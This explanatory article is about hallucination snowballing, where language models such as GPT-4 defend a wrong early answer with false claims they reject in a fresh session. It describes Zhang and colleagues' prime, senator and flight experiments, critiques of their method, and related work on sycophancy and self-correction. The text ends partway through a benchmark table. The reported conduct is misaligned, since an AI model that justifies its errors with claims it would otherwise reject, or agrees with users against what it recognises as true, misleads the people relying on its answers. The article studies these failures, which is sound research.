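# How language models justify an early wrong answer

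## What a snowballed justification is

A language model that answers a question wrongly often goes on to explain its answer, and the explanation can contain false claims that the model rejects when asked about them separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this effect hallucination snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. In their opening example, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 said it was not, claiming that 9677 equals 13 times 745. When they asked in a new session, without the first answer, whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 said no.

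The multiplication is wrong too. 13 times 745 is 9685, and the last digit alone shows the error, since 13 times any number ending in 5 also ends in 5. GPT-4 had supported a wrong answer with bad arithmetic, then contradicted that arithmetic once the wrong answer was no longer in its context.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and that token joins the end of the text. Then the next step begins. The text already written is called the prefix, and it includes both the user's prompt and whatever the model has produced so far. The probability of a whole response is therefore a chain of conditional probabilities:

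P(response) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

*Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains that a model of this kind cannot revise tokens it has already sampled, so mistakes carry forward. Once GPT-4 has written that 9677 is not prime, those words are part of the input for every later token. The model can still write later that it made a mistake, and Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do this in a small number of cases.

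Unlike GPT-4, which writes from left to right, diffusion language models start from a full-length draft of blanks and fill in all the positions over several rounds. According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026), the plain version still never changes a position once it has filled it, and only variants that blank out tokens again can revise them.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The term covers errors with quite different causes, so snowballing needs its own definition.

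The order of the answer and the reasoning also matters. A model can state its answer and then explain it (answer-first format), or write out its reasoning and then state the answer (reasoning-first format). Reasoning written before the answer is called a chain of thought, and developers now train reasoning models to write a long one before they respond.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) prints an answer-first and a reasoning-first response to the same riddle, both adapted from real responses. The riddle describes something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The answer-first response opens with "sugar cube" and then makes the clues fit by claiming that a sugar cube is white but looks dark once it is in the coffee, and that people often keep sugar on a high shelf. The reasoning-first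 response tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. It also makes some strained claims, such as that a candle "gets ground down as it burns", but it makes them before it has an answer to justify, and it drops the candle a few lines later.

The answer-first format encourages early commitment, which means stating or settling on an answer before doing the computation needed to find it. Showing by trial division that 9677 is prime takes 25 divisions, one for each prime up to its square root, about 98. GPT-4 answered before writing down any of them. Reasoning models have made this format less common, but application developers can still ask for it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes instructions that require the conclusion first, which make the model commit to an answer before it has produced the reasoning that should inform it.

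One more piece of background concerns training. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Developers then refine its behaviour, and one common method is approval training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Collecting such judgements for every response would cost too much, so, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) sets out, developers train a second model to stand in for the raters. This is the reward model. It gives each response a score, and its training fits the scores to the human choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula:

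P(raters prefer response A to response B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Further training then pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. The score predicts what raters will like, so it may not track truth if the raters missed errors.

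### Three conditions

A snowballed claim is a false claim that supports an error the model made earlier in the same response. The same model must also reject the claim in a new session that does not contain the original answer.

GPT-4's claim that 13 is a factor of 9677 meets all three conditions, but many other statements in a bad explanation don't. A model can support a wrong answer with true statements, or make a false remark that supports nothing. It can also make a false claim in support of an error and stand by it when asked again.

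Zhang and colleagues give an example of that last case. They asked GPT-4 whether any US senator had represented North Carolina and studied at Dartmouth College. GPT-4 named Willis Smith, who represented North Carolina but never attended Dartmouth. In a new session, it again said that Smith was a Dartmouth graduate and gave a graduation year, so Zhang and colleagues did not count the claim as snowballed. Most of the false supporting claims they tested did count, because ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

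The definition is about behaviour. It requires only that GPT-4 correctly says 13 does not divide 9677 when its earlier answer is absent, not that it "knew" this all along, in whatever sense a model knows things. This makes the definition easy to apply, but it also makes the result depend on how the researcher words the separate question and how many times they ask it.

### Missing knowledge

The usual explanation for a hallucination is a knowledge gap, meaning that the model states something false because it lacks the fact. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date on each of three attempts (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

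Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned, and a birthday that appears only once in the training text is hard to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a statistical analysis predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong after the first stage of training. A separate check would help little, because the model has no stored fact with which to reject a wrong date, and asking again just produces another guess.

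The two failures also call for different remedies, as Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) showed in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* with three open models of seven to nine billion parameters. They asked each trivia question six times under a neutral prompt. If the right answer never appeared, they treated the model as lacking the knowledge. If it appeared all six times, they treated the model as knowing the answer and changed the prompt to see whether it would then answer wrongly. It did in 4% to 24% of cases, depending on the model, question set and prompt.

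Adding a line to the prompt that asked for entirely factual answers recovered the right answer in 9% to 51% of the cases where the model had the knowledge, and in at most about 3% of the cases where it didn't. A different prompt may therefore be enough when the model has the fact, but a model that lacks it needs an outside source or has to decline to answer.

Errors made despite knowledge include more than snowballed claims. The prompt that most often misled the models in Simhi's study contained wrong answers to other questions that the researchers had planted, whereas a snowballed claim supports an error the model made itself. Their method does show that a single separate check is weak evidence of knowledge. They credited a model with knowing something only if it answered correctly six times out of six, and they set aside questions it got right only some of the time. If a model made a false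 claim about one of those questions and then rejected it in a separate check, it would be hard to tell whether the claim was snowballed or the model had just guessed right the second time.

More recent work also finds that missing knowledge only partly explains false claims. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that in long responses from open models, one false claim made the next one more likely. The study checked whether evidence on the web supported each claim, but not whether the model would reject the claim in a new session. The result therefore confirms that errors build on one another in newer models, but doesn't show how many of them are snowballed in the strict sense.

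### Pressure from the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to flatter or agree with its user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define the factual kind as endorsing a claim that the model would otherwise recognise as false, because the user appears to support it. A snowballed claim is similar, since the model would also reject it under other conditions, but the pressure to endorse it comes from the model's own earlier text rather than from the user. When GPT-4 said that 9677 was composite, the user had asked a neutral question, and only the model's own text supported the wrong answer.

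Shapira and colleagues give some reason to doubt that this difference is fundamental. They tested two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models on multiple-choice questions, adding a statement in favour of a wrong option and varying its supposed source. A credible outside source swayed the models far more often than the user's own belief did. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference. The researchers conclude that factual sycophancy is a failure of a generally useful process, in which a model revises its answers based on whatever its context contains. If so, snowballing might be a closely related failure, in which the model gives too much weight to its own earlier words. But the false claims in these experiments came from users and outside sources, so this is a conjecture.

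*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that compared the two kinds of pressure directly. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again with added advice that supposedly came from another model. They either left Gemma's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". Across all the kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Gemma never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and it received no advice.

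Opposing advice, however, moved Gemma's confidence too far. When the first answer was hidden, confidence shifted about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, would justify. So Gemma gave too much weight both to its own answer when it was visible and to outside contradiction. These two tendencies had opposite effects in this experiment, which is a good reason to study them separately even if they turn out to share a mechanism. Gemma only had to pick an option, not defend it, so the experiment measured commitment to an answer but not the false claims that can follow from one.

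### Why the explanation looks sound

People tend to trust an explanation whose parts agree with one another, and the parts of a snowballed explanation usually do. If 13 times 745 were 9677, then 9677 would not be prime. The inference is valid and only the premise is false, so a reader who checks only whether the conclusion follows will miss the error.

The fault is harder to spot in a longer explanation. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 had a list of one-way flights and had to say whether a traveller could get from city F to city I. It wrongly answered yes and gave this route: F to H, H to K, K to G, G to B, B to I. Each flight leaves from the city where the previous one landed, and all but the K to G flight are on the list. When the researchers asked about that flight in a new session, with the same list in the prompt, GPT-4 said there was no such flight. The prompt contained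 everything the model needed, so missing knowledge can't explain the error.

Agreement between statements is good evidence when the statements have independent origins, as when two witnesses who have never met tell the same story. In a snowballed explanation, one model wrote every step with the wrong answer already in the prefix, so agreement between the steps shows only that the explanation fits the answer. To find the fault, a reader has to compare each claim separately with something outside the response, such as the list of flights or a calculator. The separate check does much the same thing, with the model itself as the outside source.

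### Two open questions

GPT-4 gave its answer about 9677 in 2023, and models have changed a lot since then. How much the effect still matters depends largely on two questions.

Reasoning before answering may not prevent a snowballed justification. If early commitment causes the problem, a model that reasons first should have no wrong answer to defend. But a model that writes its answer last may still have settled on it internally beforehand and written reasoning to match, which is known as post-hoc reasoning. A chain of thought can also contain an early error that later steps may build on.

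The other question is whether training on human approval strengthens the effect. Raters see a finished response, and they may prefer a confident, coherent explanation to one that stops halfway to admit a mistake. If so, the reward model would learn that preference and pass it on to the language model. This is plausible, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence against a similar argument about sycophancy. It suggests that sycophancy arises mainly in the earlier stages of training and that training on human preferences plays a secondary role. Snowballing may have different causes, so the question needs its own evidence.

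## The experiment that separated false claims from missing knowledge

The 9677 example comes from a 1,500-question experiment. That experiment is still the main evidence that models defend wrong answers with claims they would otherwise reject. Zhang and colleagues posted the results in May 2023 and presented a longer version at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in July 2024. The first version covered GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The longer one added Llama 2 70B Chat, an open model from Meta, which let the researchers try a method that OpenAI's interface did not support.

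Newer models have replaced all three, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The method is still the obvious way to tell a snowballed claim from a knowledge gap, though it has a weakness that later work has only partly fixed.

### Why the researchers expected the effect

Zhang and colleagues predicted snowballing when the prompt leads the model to state its answer first and finding the right answer takes more sequential steps than the model can carry out while producing one token.

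People usually answer a yes/no question before explaining, and the researchers expected models to have learned the same format. The first token was Yes or No in 95.67% of GPT-4's responses and 98.40% of GPT-3.5's. In the rest, the models often committed to an answer within a few words, with an opening such as "There is no record of a U.S. Senator". If the answer is wrong, any explanation that supports it must contain a false premise or an invalid step.

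The claim about sequential steps is based on theory. A transformer, the type of network behind all three models, produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but the layers run one after another. A calculation where each step needs the previous result can therefore require more layers than the model has.

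Complexity theory makes this precise with a class of problems called TC0. A problem belongs to TC0 if circuits of constant depth can solve it however large the input becomes, using a number of gates that grows only polynomially and gates that can take a majority vote over their inputs. William Merrill, one of Zhang's co-authors, and Ashish Sabharwal had shown that a transformer with limited numerical precision can't solve any problem outside TC0 in a single generation step. For the flight questions, the argument then runs as follows:

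1. Deciding whether a route connects two points in a network is complete for L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input size. "Complete" means that every other problem in L can be translated into this one.
2. If TC0 contained the route problem, it would therefore contain all of L.
3. Theorists generally believe that it doesn't.
4. If they are right, no transformer can answer every question of this kind with its first token.

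(For one-way links such as flights, the route problem is complete for NL, a class that contains L. The argument is then at least as strong as Zhang and colleagues make it.)

This supports the prediction less than it seems. Step 3 is a conjecture, and even if true, it wouldn't settle the case of primes. Mathematicians have an efficient test for primality, but nobody has shown that the problem lies outside L, so it could be in TC0 even if TC0 and L differ.

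The theorem also concerns inputs that grow without limit. It implies that a given transformer fails beyond some size, which could be far larger than a list of 12 flights or a five-digit number. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but they did not measure that size. In the flight network they print, the 14 cities form two separate trees of seven, and no route is longer than two flights. Looking for routes of at most two flights is in TC0, however many cities there are, so the theorem can't explain why GPT-4 got the flight questions wrong.

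The argument does not apply to the senator questions. Answering one requires recalling who has represented a state and where each of them studied. This may well be too much for a single token, but no theorem proves that it is.

### Three sets of questions

Each of the three sets has 500 yes/no questions, and within a set the correct answer never changes.

For the prime questions, the researchers drew 500 primes at random between 1,000 and 20,000 and asked whether each was prime, so the correct answer is always yes. For the senator questions, they paired US states with twelve well-known colleges and asked whether the state had ever had a senator who studied at the college. They left out the ten colleges that had educated the most members of Congress and removed by hand every pair for which such a senator existed, so the correct answer is always no.

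The flight questions list 12 one-way flights and ask whether a series of flights leads from one city to another. The answer is again always no, because the two cities are in different trees of flights. The starting city always has departures and the destination always has an arrival, so checking either city alone isn't enough to answer the question.

The correct answers were fixed so that a wrong answer would usually come with a specific false claim that is easy to check. A model that wrongly calls a prime composite will usually offer factors, one that wrongly says a senator existed will name somebody, and one that wrongly finds a route will list the flights. The fixed answers also cause the experiment's main weakness.

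### The separate check

The researchers put the questions to the OpenAI models in April and May 2023. They gave the models no worked examples and had them pick the most probable token at every step. Whenever a model answered wrongly, it also gave a justification.

The researchers next identified the false claim in each response. For the questions about primes and senators, they used GPT-3.5 to extract the factors or the name. They checked 30 extractions of each kind and found no mistakes. They picked out the false flight claims by hand. Then, in a new session, they asked the model about each claim alone.

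For primes, they asked about each factor in turn. GPT-4 had factored 9791 into 13 and 751, for example, and it rejected both.

The researchers checked each claim about a senator with two questions, one about the state and one about the college. GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania. In the new session, it answered that he had represented New Hampshire but had studied at Bowdoin College in Maine. For flights, the researchers repeated the list and asked whether the doubtful flight was on it, or whether two consecutive flights connected.

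In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues conclude that because a model recognises most of its false claims, it must have had the knowledge needed to avoid them.

### Results

| Model | Questions | Wrong answers (of 500) | False claims rejected in the separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Primes | 339 (67.8%) | 125 of 339 (36.9%) |
| GPT-3.5 | Senators | 153 (30.6%) | 98 of 153 (64.1%) |
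| GPT-3.5 | Flights | 410 (82.0%) | 396 of 410 (96.6%) |
| GPT-4 | Primes | 374 (74.8%) | 346 of 374 (92.5%) |
| GPT-4 | Senators | 435 (87.0%) | 323 of 435 (74.3%) |
| GPT-4 | Flights | 442 (88.4%) | 417 of 442 (94.3%) |
| Llama 2 70B | Primes | 248 (49.6%) | 215 of 248 (86.7%) |
| Llama 2 70B | Senators | 265 (53.0%) | 257 of 265 (97.0%) |
| Llama 2 70B | Flights | 487 (97.4%) | 474 of 487 (97.3%) |

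GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on every set, although most people considered GPT-4 the better model. It was wrong on 1,251 of the 1,500 questions, compared with 902 for GPT-3.5 and 1,000 for Llama 2.

Recognition varied much more than the summary figures suggest. GPT-3.5 rejected nearly all of its invented flights but only 125 of its 339 false factorisations. It did not reject the other 214, so by Zhang's definition most of its false claims about primes were not snowballed. A knowledge gap could reasonably explain many of them.

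In the abstract of the conference version, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 can identify 67%, 87% and 94% of their incorrect claims. Each figure is the average of three percentages, one per set, so GPT-3.5's 153 senator errors get the same weight as its 410 flight errors. The paper also misprints GPT-3.5's senator result, 98 out of 153, as 68.6%. The correct figure is 64.1%, which lowers the model's average to about 66%. Pooling GPT-3.5's three sets gives 68.6%, which may be the source of the error. Pooling makes little difference for the other two models, giving 86.8% for GPT-4 and 94.6% for Llama 2.

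These percentages count only the questions that the model had already answered wrongly. Across all 1,500 questions, a snowballed claim appeared in 41% of responses from GPT-3.5, 72% from GPT-4 and 63% from Llama 2. The researchers chose the questions because they expected models to fail them, so even these figures don't measure how often snowballing happens in ordinary use.

### Other ways of choosing tokens

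If the error starts with the first token, choosing that token differently might help. Zhang and colleagues first raised the temperature, a setting that gives less probable tokens a better chance. At temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, GPT-3.5 was still wrong on about 58% of questions, GPT-4 on about 82%, and Llama 2 on 67% to 71%. The average rate at which the models recognized their own false claims changed by about two percentage points at most. The researchers didn't test methods that restrict the choice to the most probable tokens, because these could only make an immediate yes or no more likely.

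Beam search seemed more promising. It keeps several candidate responses instead of one and compares their total probabilities as they grow. A candidate that begins with the right answer, or with no answer, could in principle overtake one that begins with a wrong answer and then has to produce an unlikely explanation. The researchers tried this with ten candidates on Llama 2, since OpenAI's interface didn't allow it.

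With beam search, Llama 2's errors on primes fell from 49.6% to 35.2%, but its errors on senators rose from 53.0% to 73.0%. Flight errors fell slightly, leaving the total at exactly 1,000 wrong answers, the same as before. The match may be due to a recording error, because one of the paper's tables gives 459 wrong flight answers under beam search and another gives 495. Either way, beam search changed which questions Llama 2 got wrong without making it more accurate overall. Asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to reason step by step helped far more.

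### The 2024 rerun

OpenAI kept updating its models, so the researchers repeated the main experiment in March 2024. They concluded that the new numbers supported their original findings. The averages do, with errors of 89% for GPT-3.5 and 76% for GPT-4, and average recognition above 90% for both. But the individual sets changed a great deal:

| Model and questions | Wrong, 2023 | Wrong, 2024 | Rejected, 2023 | Rejected, 2024 |
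|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, primes | 67.8% | 94.6% | 36.9% | 99.4% |
| GPT-3.5, senators | 30.6% | 74.2% | 64.1% | 77.1% or 97.8% |
| GPT-3.5, flights | 82.0% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4, primes | 74.8% | 98.8% | 92.5% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4, senators | 87.0% | 52.6% | 74.3% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4, flights | 88.4% | 76.2% | 94.3% | 93.4% |

The entry for GPT-3.5 and senators is uncertain because two tables conflict. One lists 371 wrong answers, but the other uses 471 as the denominator for the 363 rejected claims. GPT-3.5 rejected 97.8% of its claims about senators if 371 is right, and 77.1% if 471 is right. The higher count would also raise its error rate on the questions from 74.2% to 94.2%.

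In less than a year, GPT-3.5 became much worse at recognizing primes as prime but almost perfect at rejecting false factors. It is hard to see how better or worse arithmetic could cause both changes, but a greater tendency to answer "no" would.

### Could a habit of saying no explain the results?

The correct answer is yes for every question about a prime and no for every check of a false factor. A model that always answered no would therefore get all 500 primes wrong and then pass all of its checks. This would look like snowballing in every case, even though the model answered without using any information about the numbers.

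A habit of answering no would be reasonable. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so a model that has to guess whether one is prime does best by saying no. The same is true when the question is whether a number is divisible by 13, since only one in 13 is. Guessing this way produces the pattern that Zhang and colleagues took as a sign of knowledge.

To rule this out, a researcher would also have to ask about true claims, such as whether 9673, which equals 17 times 569, is divisible by 17. The useful measure is then a difference:

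discrimination = P(model says no | claim is false) − P(model says no | claim is true)

A model that always says no has a discrimination score of 0, and one that judges every claim correctly scores 1. Zhang and colleagues report only the first term of that score, the share of false claims a model rejects. GPT-4 rejected 92.5% of the false factors in the primes test, but its discrimination score could be close to 0.9 or close to zero, depending on how often it would have rejected real factors.

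Even the score from random guessing is unclear, because the researchers asked about each factor separately but did not state how they counted mixed replies. With two factors, a model that chose at random between accepting and rejecting each one, with equal odds, would pass 75% of the checks if rejecting one factor was enough, and 25% if it had to reject both.

The objection is weaker for the flight and senator questions, where the correct answer to the original question is no. Suppose a model says no with probability q, whatever the question. It gets a share q of the prime questions wrong, and a share 1 − q of the senator and flight questions. Its error rate over the three sets is then (2 − q)/3, which is at most two thirds. GPT-4 was wrong on 83% of the questions, so a fixed probability of saying no can't explain its answers.

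The flight results show the problem most clearly. GPT-4 said yes to 88.4% of the original questions, which would put q at 11.6%. If it said yes equally often when asked about its invented flights, it would reject only 11.6% of them, but it rejected 94.3%.

The objection could still hold if a model has a different default for each kind of question, such as "yes" to "Is there a series of flights?" and "no" to "Is this a valid flight?" Fourteen cities allow 182 one-way connections and each list contained only 12, so "no" is a good guess about a connection picked at random. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the models accepted flights that were on the list. Still, the check only required looking for one line in a short list, and GPT-4 could probably do that.

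The senator checks partly control for a habit of saying no. The correct answer to the question about the state was often yes, and GPT-4 said yes in both of its examples printed in the paper. For Hale, it then rejected the University of Pennsylvania and named the right college, which a habit of saying no wouldn't produce. These are only two examples, though, and the paper doesn't report how often the models got the state question right.

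Another problem in all three sets is that the separate check removes the earlier answer but also gives the model an easier task. Finding factors of a four-digit number is harder than deciding whether 13 is one of them, so a model might invent a wrong factor when asked for factors, even if it had never committed to an answer. If the model recognizes in the separate check that the claim is false, this shows that it could reject the claim. To show that the earlier answer caused the claim, an experiment would have to change that answer and keep the task the same.

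### Later controls

People noticed the missing composite numbers during a debate about whether GPT-4 was getting worse, as many users believed in 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's models. Its first draft included a test on 500 numbers, all prime.

A critique titled *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out the problem and added 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that none had an easily spotted factor. All four versions did badly on this fuller test. GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so the apparent collapse in its ability was largely a change in its default guess. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction.

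The revised study used Zhang's 500 primes and 500 composites from the same range. When Chen and colleagues asked for a plain yes or no, accuracy was between 50.5% and 60.4% across the four versions. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. These models could barely tell primes from composites when they had to answer at once, which is useful evidence for Zhang's prediction, whatever the complexity theorem implies about small numbers.

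It also supports the objection. In another part of the study, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version of GPT-4 gave none, and its replies averaged 3.9 characters. It called 98.7% of the numbers composite (the paper gives 99.7%, an addition error), including nearly all of the composites and 97.6% of the primes. On a test made only of primes, the same behaviour would look like a severe and specific failure.

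The March version of GPT-4, given the step-by-step prompt, reached 84% in this study, whereas the critique found that it was only guessing. The choice of composites probably explains much of the gap. More than half of the composite numbers in the range are even, and a model can reject those from the last digit. The critique had removed all such easy cases.

One response in the study also shows that a wrong start doesn't always lead to a false justification. When asked whether 17077 is prime, the March version of GPT-3.5 began with "No". It then correctly reported that no odd number up to the square root divides 17077, and concluded that the number was prime. This explanation contradicted the initial answer, so the early mistake didn't produce a snowballed claim.

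These tests show that default guesses caused many of the original errors on primes. They don't show how much those defaults inflated the recognition rates, because neither test asked the models about their factors in a new session. GPT-3.5 in 2023 is a clear exception, since it called most of Zhang's primes composite and then accepted most of its own false factors. A general habit of saying no would have led it to reject them.

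*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of tests for false statements, examined cases in which six open models had given the wrong college for a senator and searched large collections of web text for the right one. The correct college was often in the text searched for the Llama models. That text was a public stand-in, because Meta hasn't published the exact training data, and a model doesn't necessarily learn every fact in its training text. But the search doesn't depend on yes/no replies, so a habit of saying no can't affect it. The results make missing information a less likely explanation for these errors.

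### Reruns on newer models

HALoGEN also includes all 1,500 of Zhang's questions, with an added instruction to reply yes or no first, so even models that would otherwise begin by reasoning have to commit to an answer early. Ravichander and colleagues tested 14 models from 2023 and 2024 and counted each wrong answer as a hallucination. On a scale from 0 to 1, a later version of GPT-4 had a hallucination score of 0.86 and Meta's Llama 3 70B had 0.87, so the high error rates weren't limited to the models Zhang and colleagues chose.

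The fixed answers make these scores hard to interpret as a ranking. RedPajama 3B, one of the smallest models, had the lowest and best score, 0.39. A program that always answered no would score 0.33, because it would fail only on the primes, and one that always answered yes would score 0.67. Most of the 14 models did worse than either program, which again suggests that their default answers differ from one kind of question to another.

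For more recent models, the available results come mainly from garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses. It contains tests built from all three of Zhang's sets, but by default it runs only a short version of the flight test. AVID (2026), a public database of AI failures, lists a March 2026 result in which Google's gemma-3n-E4B-it passed 90 of 100 attempts. Other AVID reports list 100 out of 100 for Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B and Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct.

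This apparent improvement on GPT-4's 88% error rate in 2023 doesn't show that the problem is solved, because the scoring rule can pass wrong answers. According to its general description, the flight detector in garak passes any response that doesn't begin with yes. That would have been a fair measure in 2023, when nearly every response began with its answer. But a newer model that begins by tracing the flights will pass even if it later invents a route. The documentation is also inconsistent, because according to a note on the same detector, a response should begin with yes to pass. The detector's name, DontStartYes, suggests that the note is wrong.

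The pass rates suggest that these newer models rarely open with a wrong yes on the flight questions. They don't show whether the models' later reasoning contains false claims, or whether the models would reject those claims in a new session, since neither HALoGEN nor garak includes a separate check. There are therefore still no recognition rates comparable to Zhang's for the models of 2025 and 2026. A proper rerun would need prime and composite numbers, possible and impossible routes, and checks on both true and false claims.

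## Why the explanation follows the wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues found that models reject most of the false claims they make in support of a wrong answer. Models still make these claims, and rarely retract the answer, partly because the answer becomes input for everything they write after it. Training also contributes, because it gives models a lot of practice at continuing correct text and very little at stopping to fix their own mistakes.

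### How the stated answer changes the odds

Call the question q, the stated answer a, and the tokens of the explanation e₁ to eₙ. The probability of the explanation is then:

P(explanation | q, a) = P(e₁ | q, a) × P(e₂ | q, a, e₁) × … × P(eₙ | q, a, e₁, …, eₙ₋₁)

Every term includes the stated answer but not whether it is true. Truth affects the result only to the extent that training has made true continuations more likely than false ones.

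An example with invented numbers shows what this can do. Suppose a model can't work out in one step whether 9677 is prime, and gives "No" a probability of 60% and "Yes" 40%. The software picks one of them and the model completes the sentence. What comes next might have these probabilities:

| What comes next | After "No, it is not prime" | After "Yes, it is prime" |
|---|---|---|
| "It equals", followed by two factors | 90% | 0% |
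| "It has no factors except 1 and itself" | 0% | 90% |
| The response ends | 9% | 9% |
| "Wait, that's wrong" | 1% | 1% |

Before the first word, the probability that the model will answer "No" is 0.6, which is close to even. After "No, it is not prime", the probability of a factorisation is 0.9, 90 times that of a retraction. Over many responses, 54% (0.6 × 0.9) would contain a factorisation, and every factorisation would be false because 9677 is prime.

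No particular factorisation has to be likely. The 90% could cover hundreds of different pairs, with 13 times 745 getting less than 1%. The model only needs a strong tendency to give factors after saying that a number is not prime. In a new session, it might still give a probability of 95% to the correct reply that 13 does not divide 9677. The two probabilities depend on different text, and nothing in how a model generates text makes them consistent.

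Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, describe the same process more generally. They define the association between a phrase in the input and a phrase in the output as:

Ψ(output phrase, input phrase) = log [P(output phrase | input phrase) ÷ P(output phrase)]

A positive value means that the input phrase makes the output phrase more likely than usual. If the phrases in a prompt act independently, their associations add up, and the model outputs a false statement when that statement's total is higher than the true alternative's. In one example, the prompt described a successful singer born in New York. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made Olmo-7B, an open model, more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film but was not born in New York.

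On this account, a wrong answer in the prefix makes certain continuations more likely, as any other phrase would. Sun and colleagues offer this as an intuition about snowballing, not a proof. The account also leaves out who wrote the answer, which matters a great deal.

### Practice on correct text

During training, a model predicts each token of an existing text from the tokens before it, even where the model would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. In use, the prefix also contains the model's own output, including any errors. This mismatch is known as exposure bias, and *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how it can lead to a cascade of errors.

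A writer who states that a number isn't prime has usually checked, so the factors that follow are real. A model can learn this connection from the text and then, in the prime questions, apply it to a "No" that was only a guess. Fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on example responses, may make this worse. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that fine-tuning treats every example as the work of an expert, which implicitly teaches the model that all the preceding steps are correct.

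A simple calculation shows how much damage this could do. Suppose a model makes an error with probability ε at each step, as long as everything before that step is correct. The chance that it has made at least one error by step k is at most kε. In the worst case, every token after the first error is also wrong, so the expected number of errors in L tokens is at most:

ε + 2ε + … + Lε = εL(L + 1)/2

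With ε = 0.001 and L = 100, that gives about 5 errors, compared with 0.1 if an error had no effect on later steps. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) also derives errors that grow with the square of the length, for a model that learns from text written by another model.

This is an upper limit, and real models may stay well below it. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) cites work that links exposure bias to hallucination in machine translation, but also work that questions how large the effect is in open-ended text. An early remedy, scheduled sampling, gradually replaced some of the correct tokens in training with tokens the model had produced.

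Teacher forcing may also help cause the wrong answer. *Looking beyond the next token* summarises an argument by Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) about tasks that need planning. When a model is trained to predict the later parts of a solution, it is given the correct earlier parts. It can then easily predict the later tokens without working out the plan, and it gets too little training on the early token that depends on the plan. If this applies to yes/no questions, the model has learned to predict the "yes" or "no" least well, even though that word determines the whole explanation.

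Exposure bias explains why a model might do worse after an error, but not why it would defend the error. A model continuing from unfamiliar text could just as well ramble or reverse itself. Exposure bias also leaves open whether the model can't correct the mistake or can but doesn't.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025, revised 2026) separated these two possibilities by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response. In the simplest example, the error was that 1 + 1 equals 3. The model said this was incorrect and gave 2 when the error was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own response, the model ended its turn without correcting it.

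Tsui used 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school-level maths problems with an inserted reasoning error, and 448 harder maths problems with errors from real model solutions. He tested 14 open models that don't produce a long chain of thought, always picking the most probable token. Another model judged whether each response reached the correct final answer. The self-correction blind spot is:

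blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 65.2% of the school-level problems when the error was in the user's message, but only 1.9% when the error was in its own response. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 1.9/65.2, or 97.1%. The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5%.

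Tsui could test few closed models, because most of them don't let a researcher write the beginning of the response. Two Claude models did:

| Model | Questions | Correct, error in user's message | Correct, error in model's response | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Trivial | 82.2% | 69.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | School maths | 88.4% | 32.8% | 62.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Harder maths | 38.2% | 8.0% | 78.9% |
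| Claude Sonnet 4 | Trivial | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57.2% |
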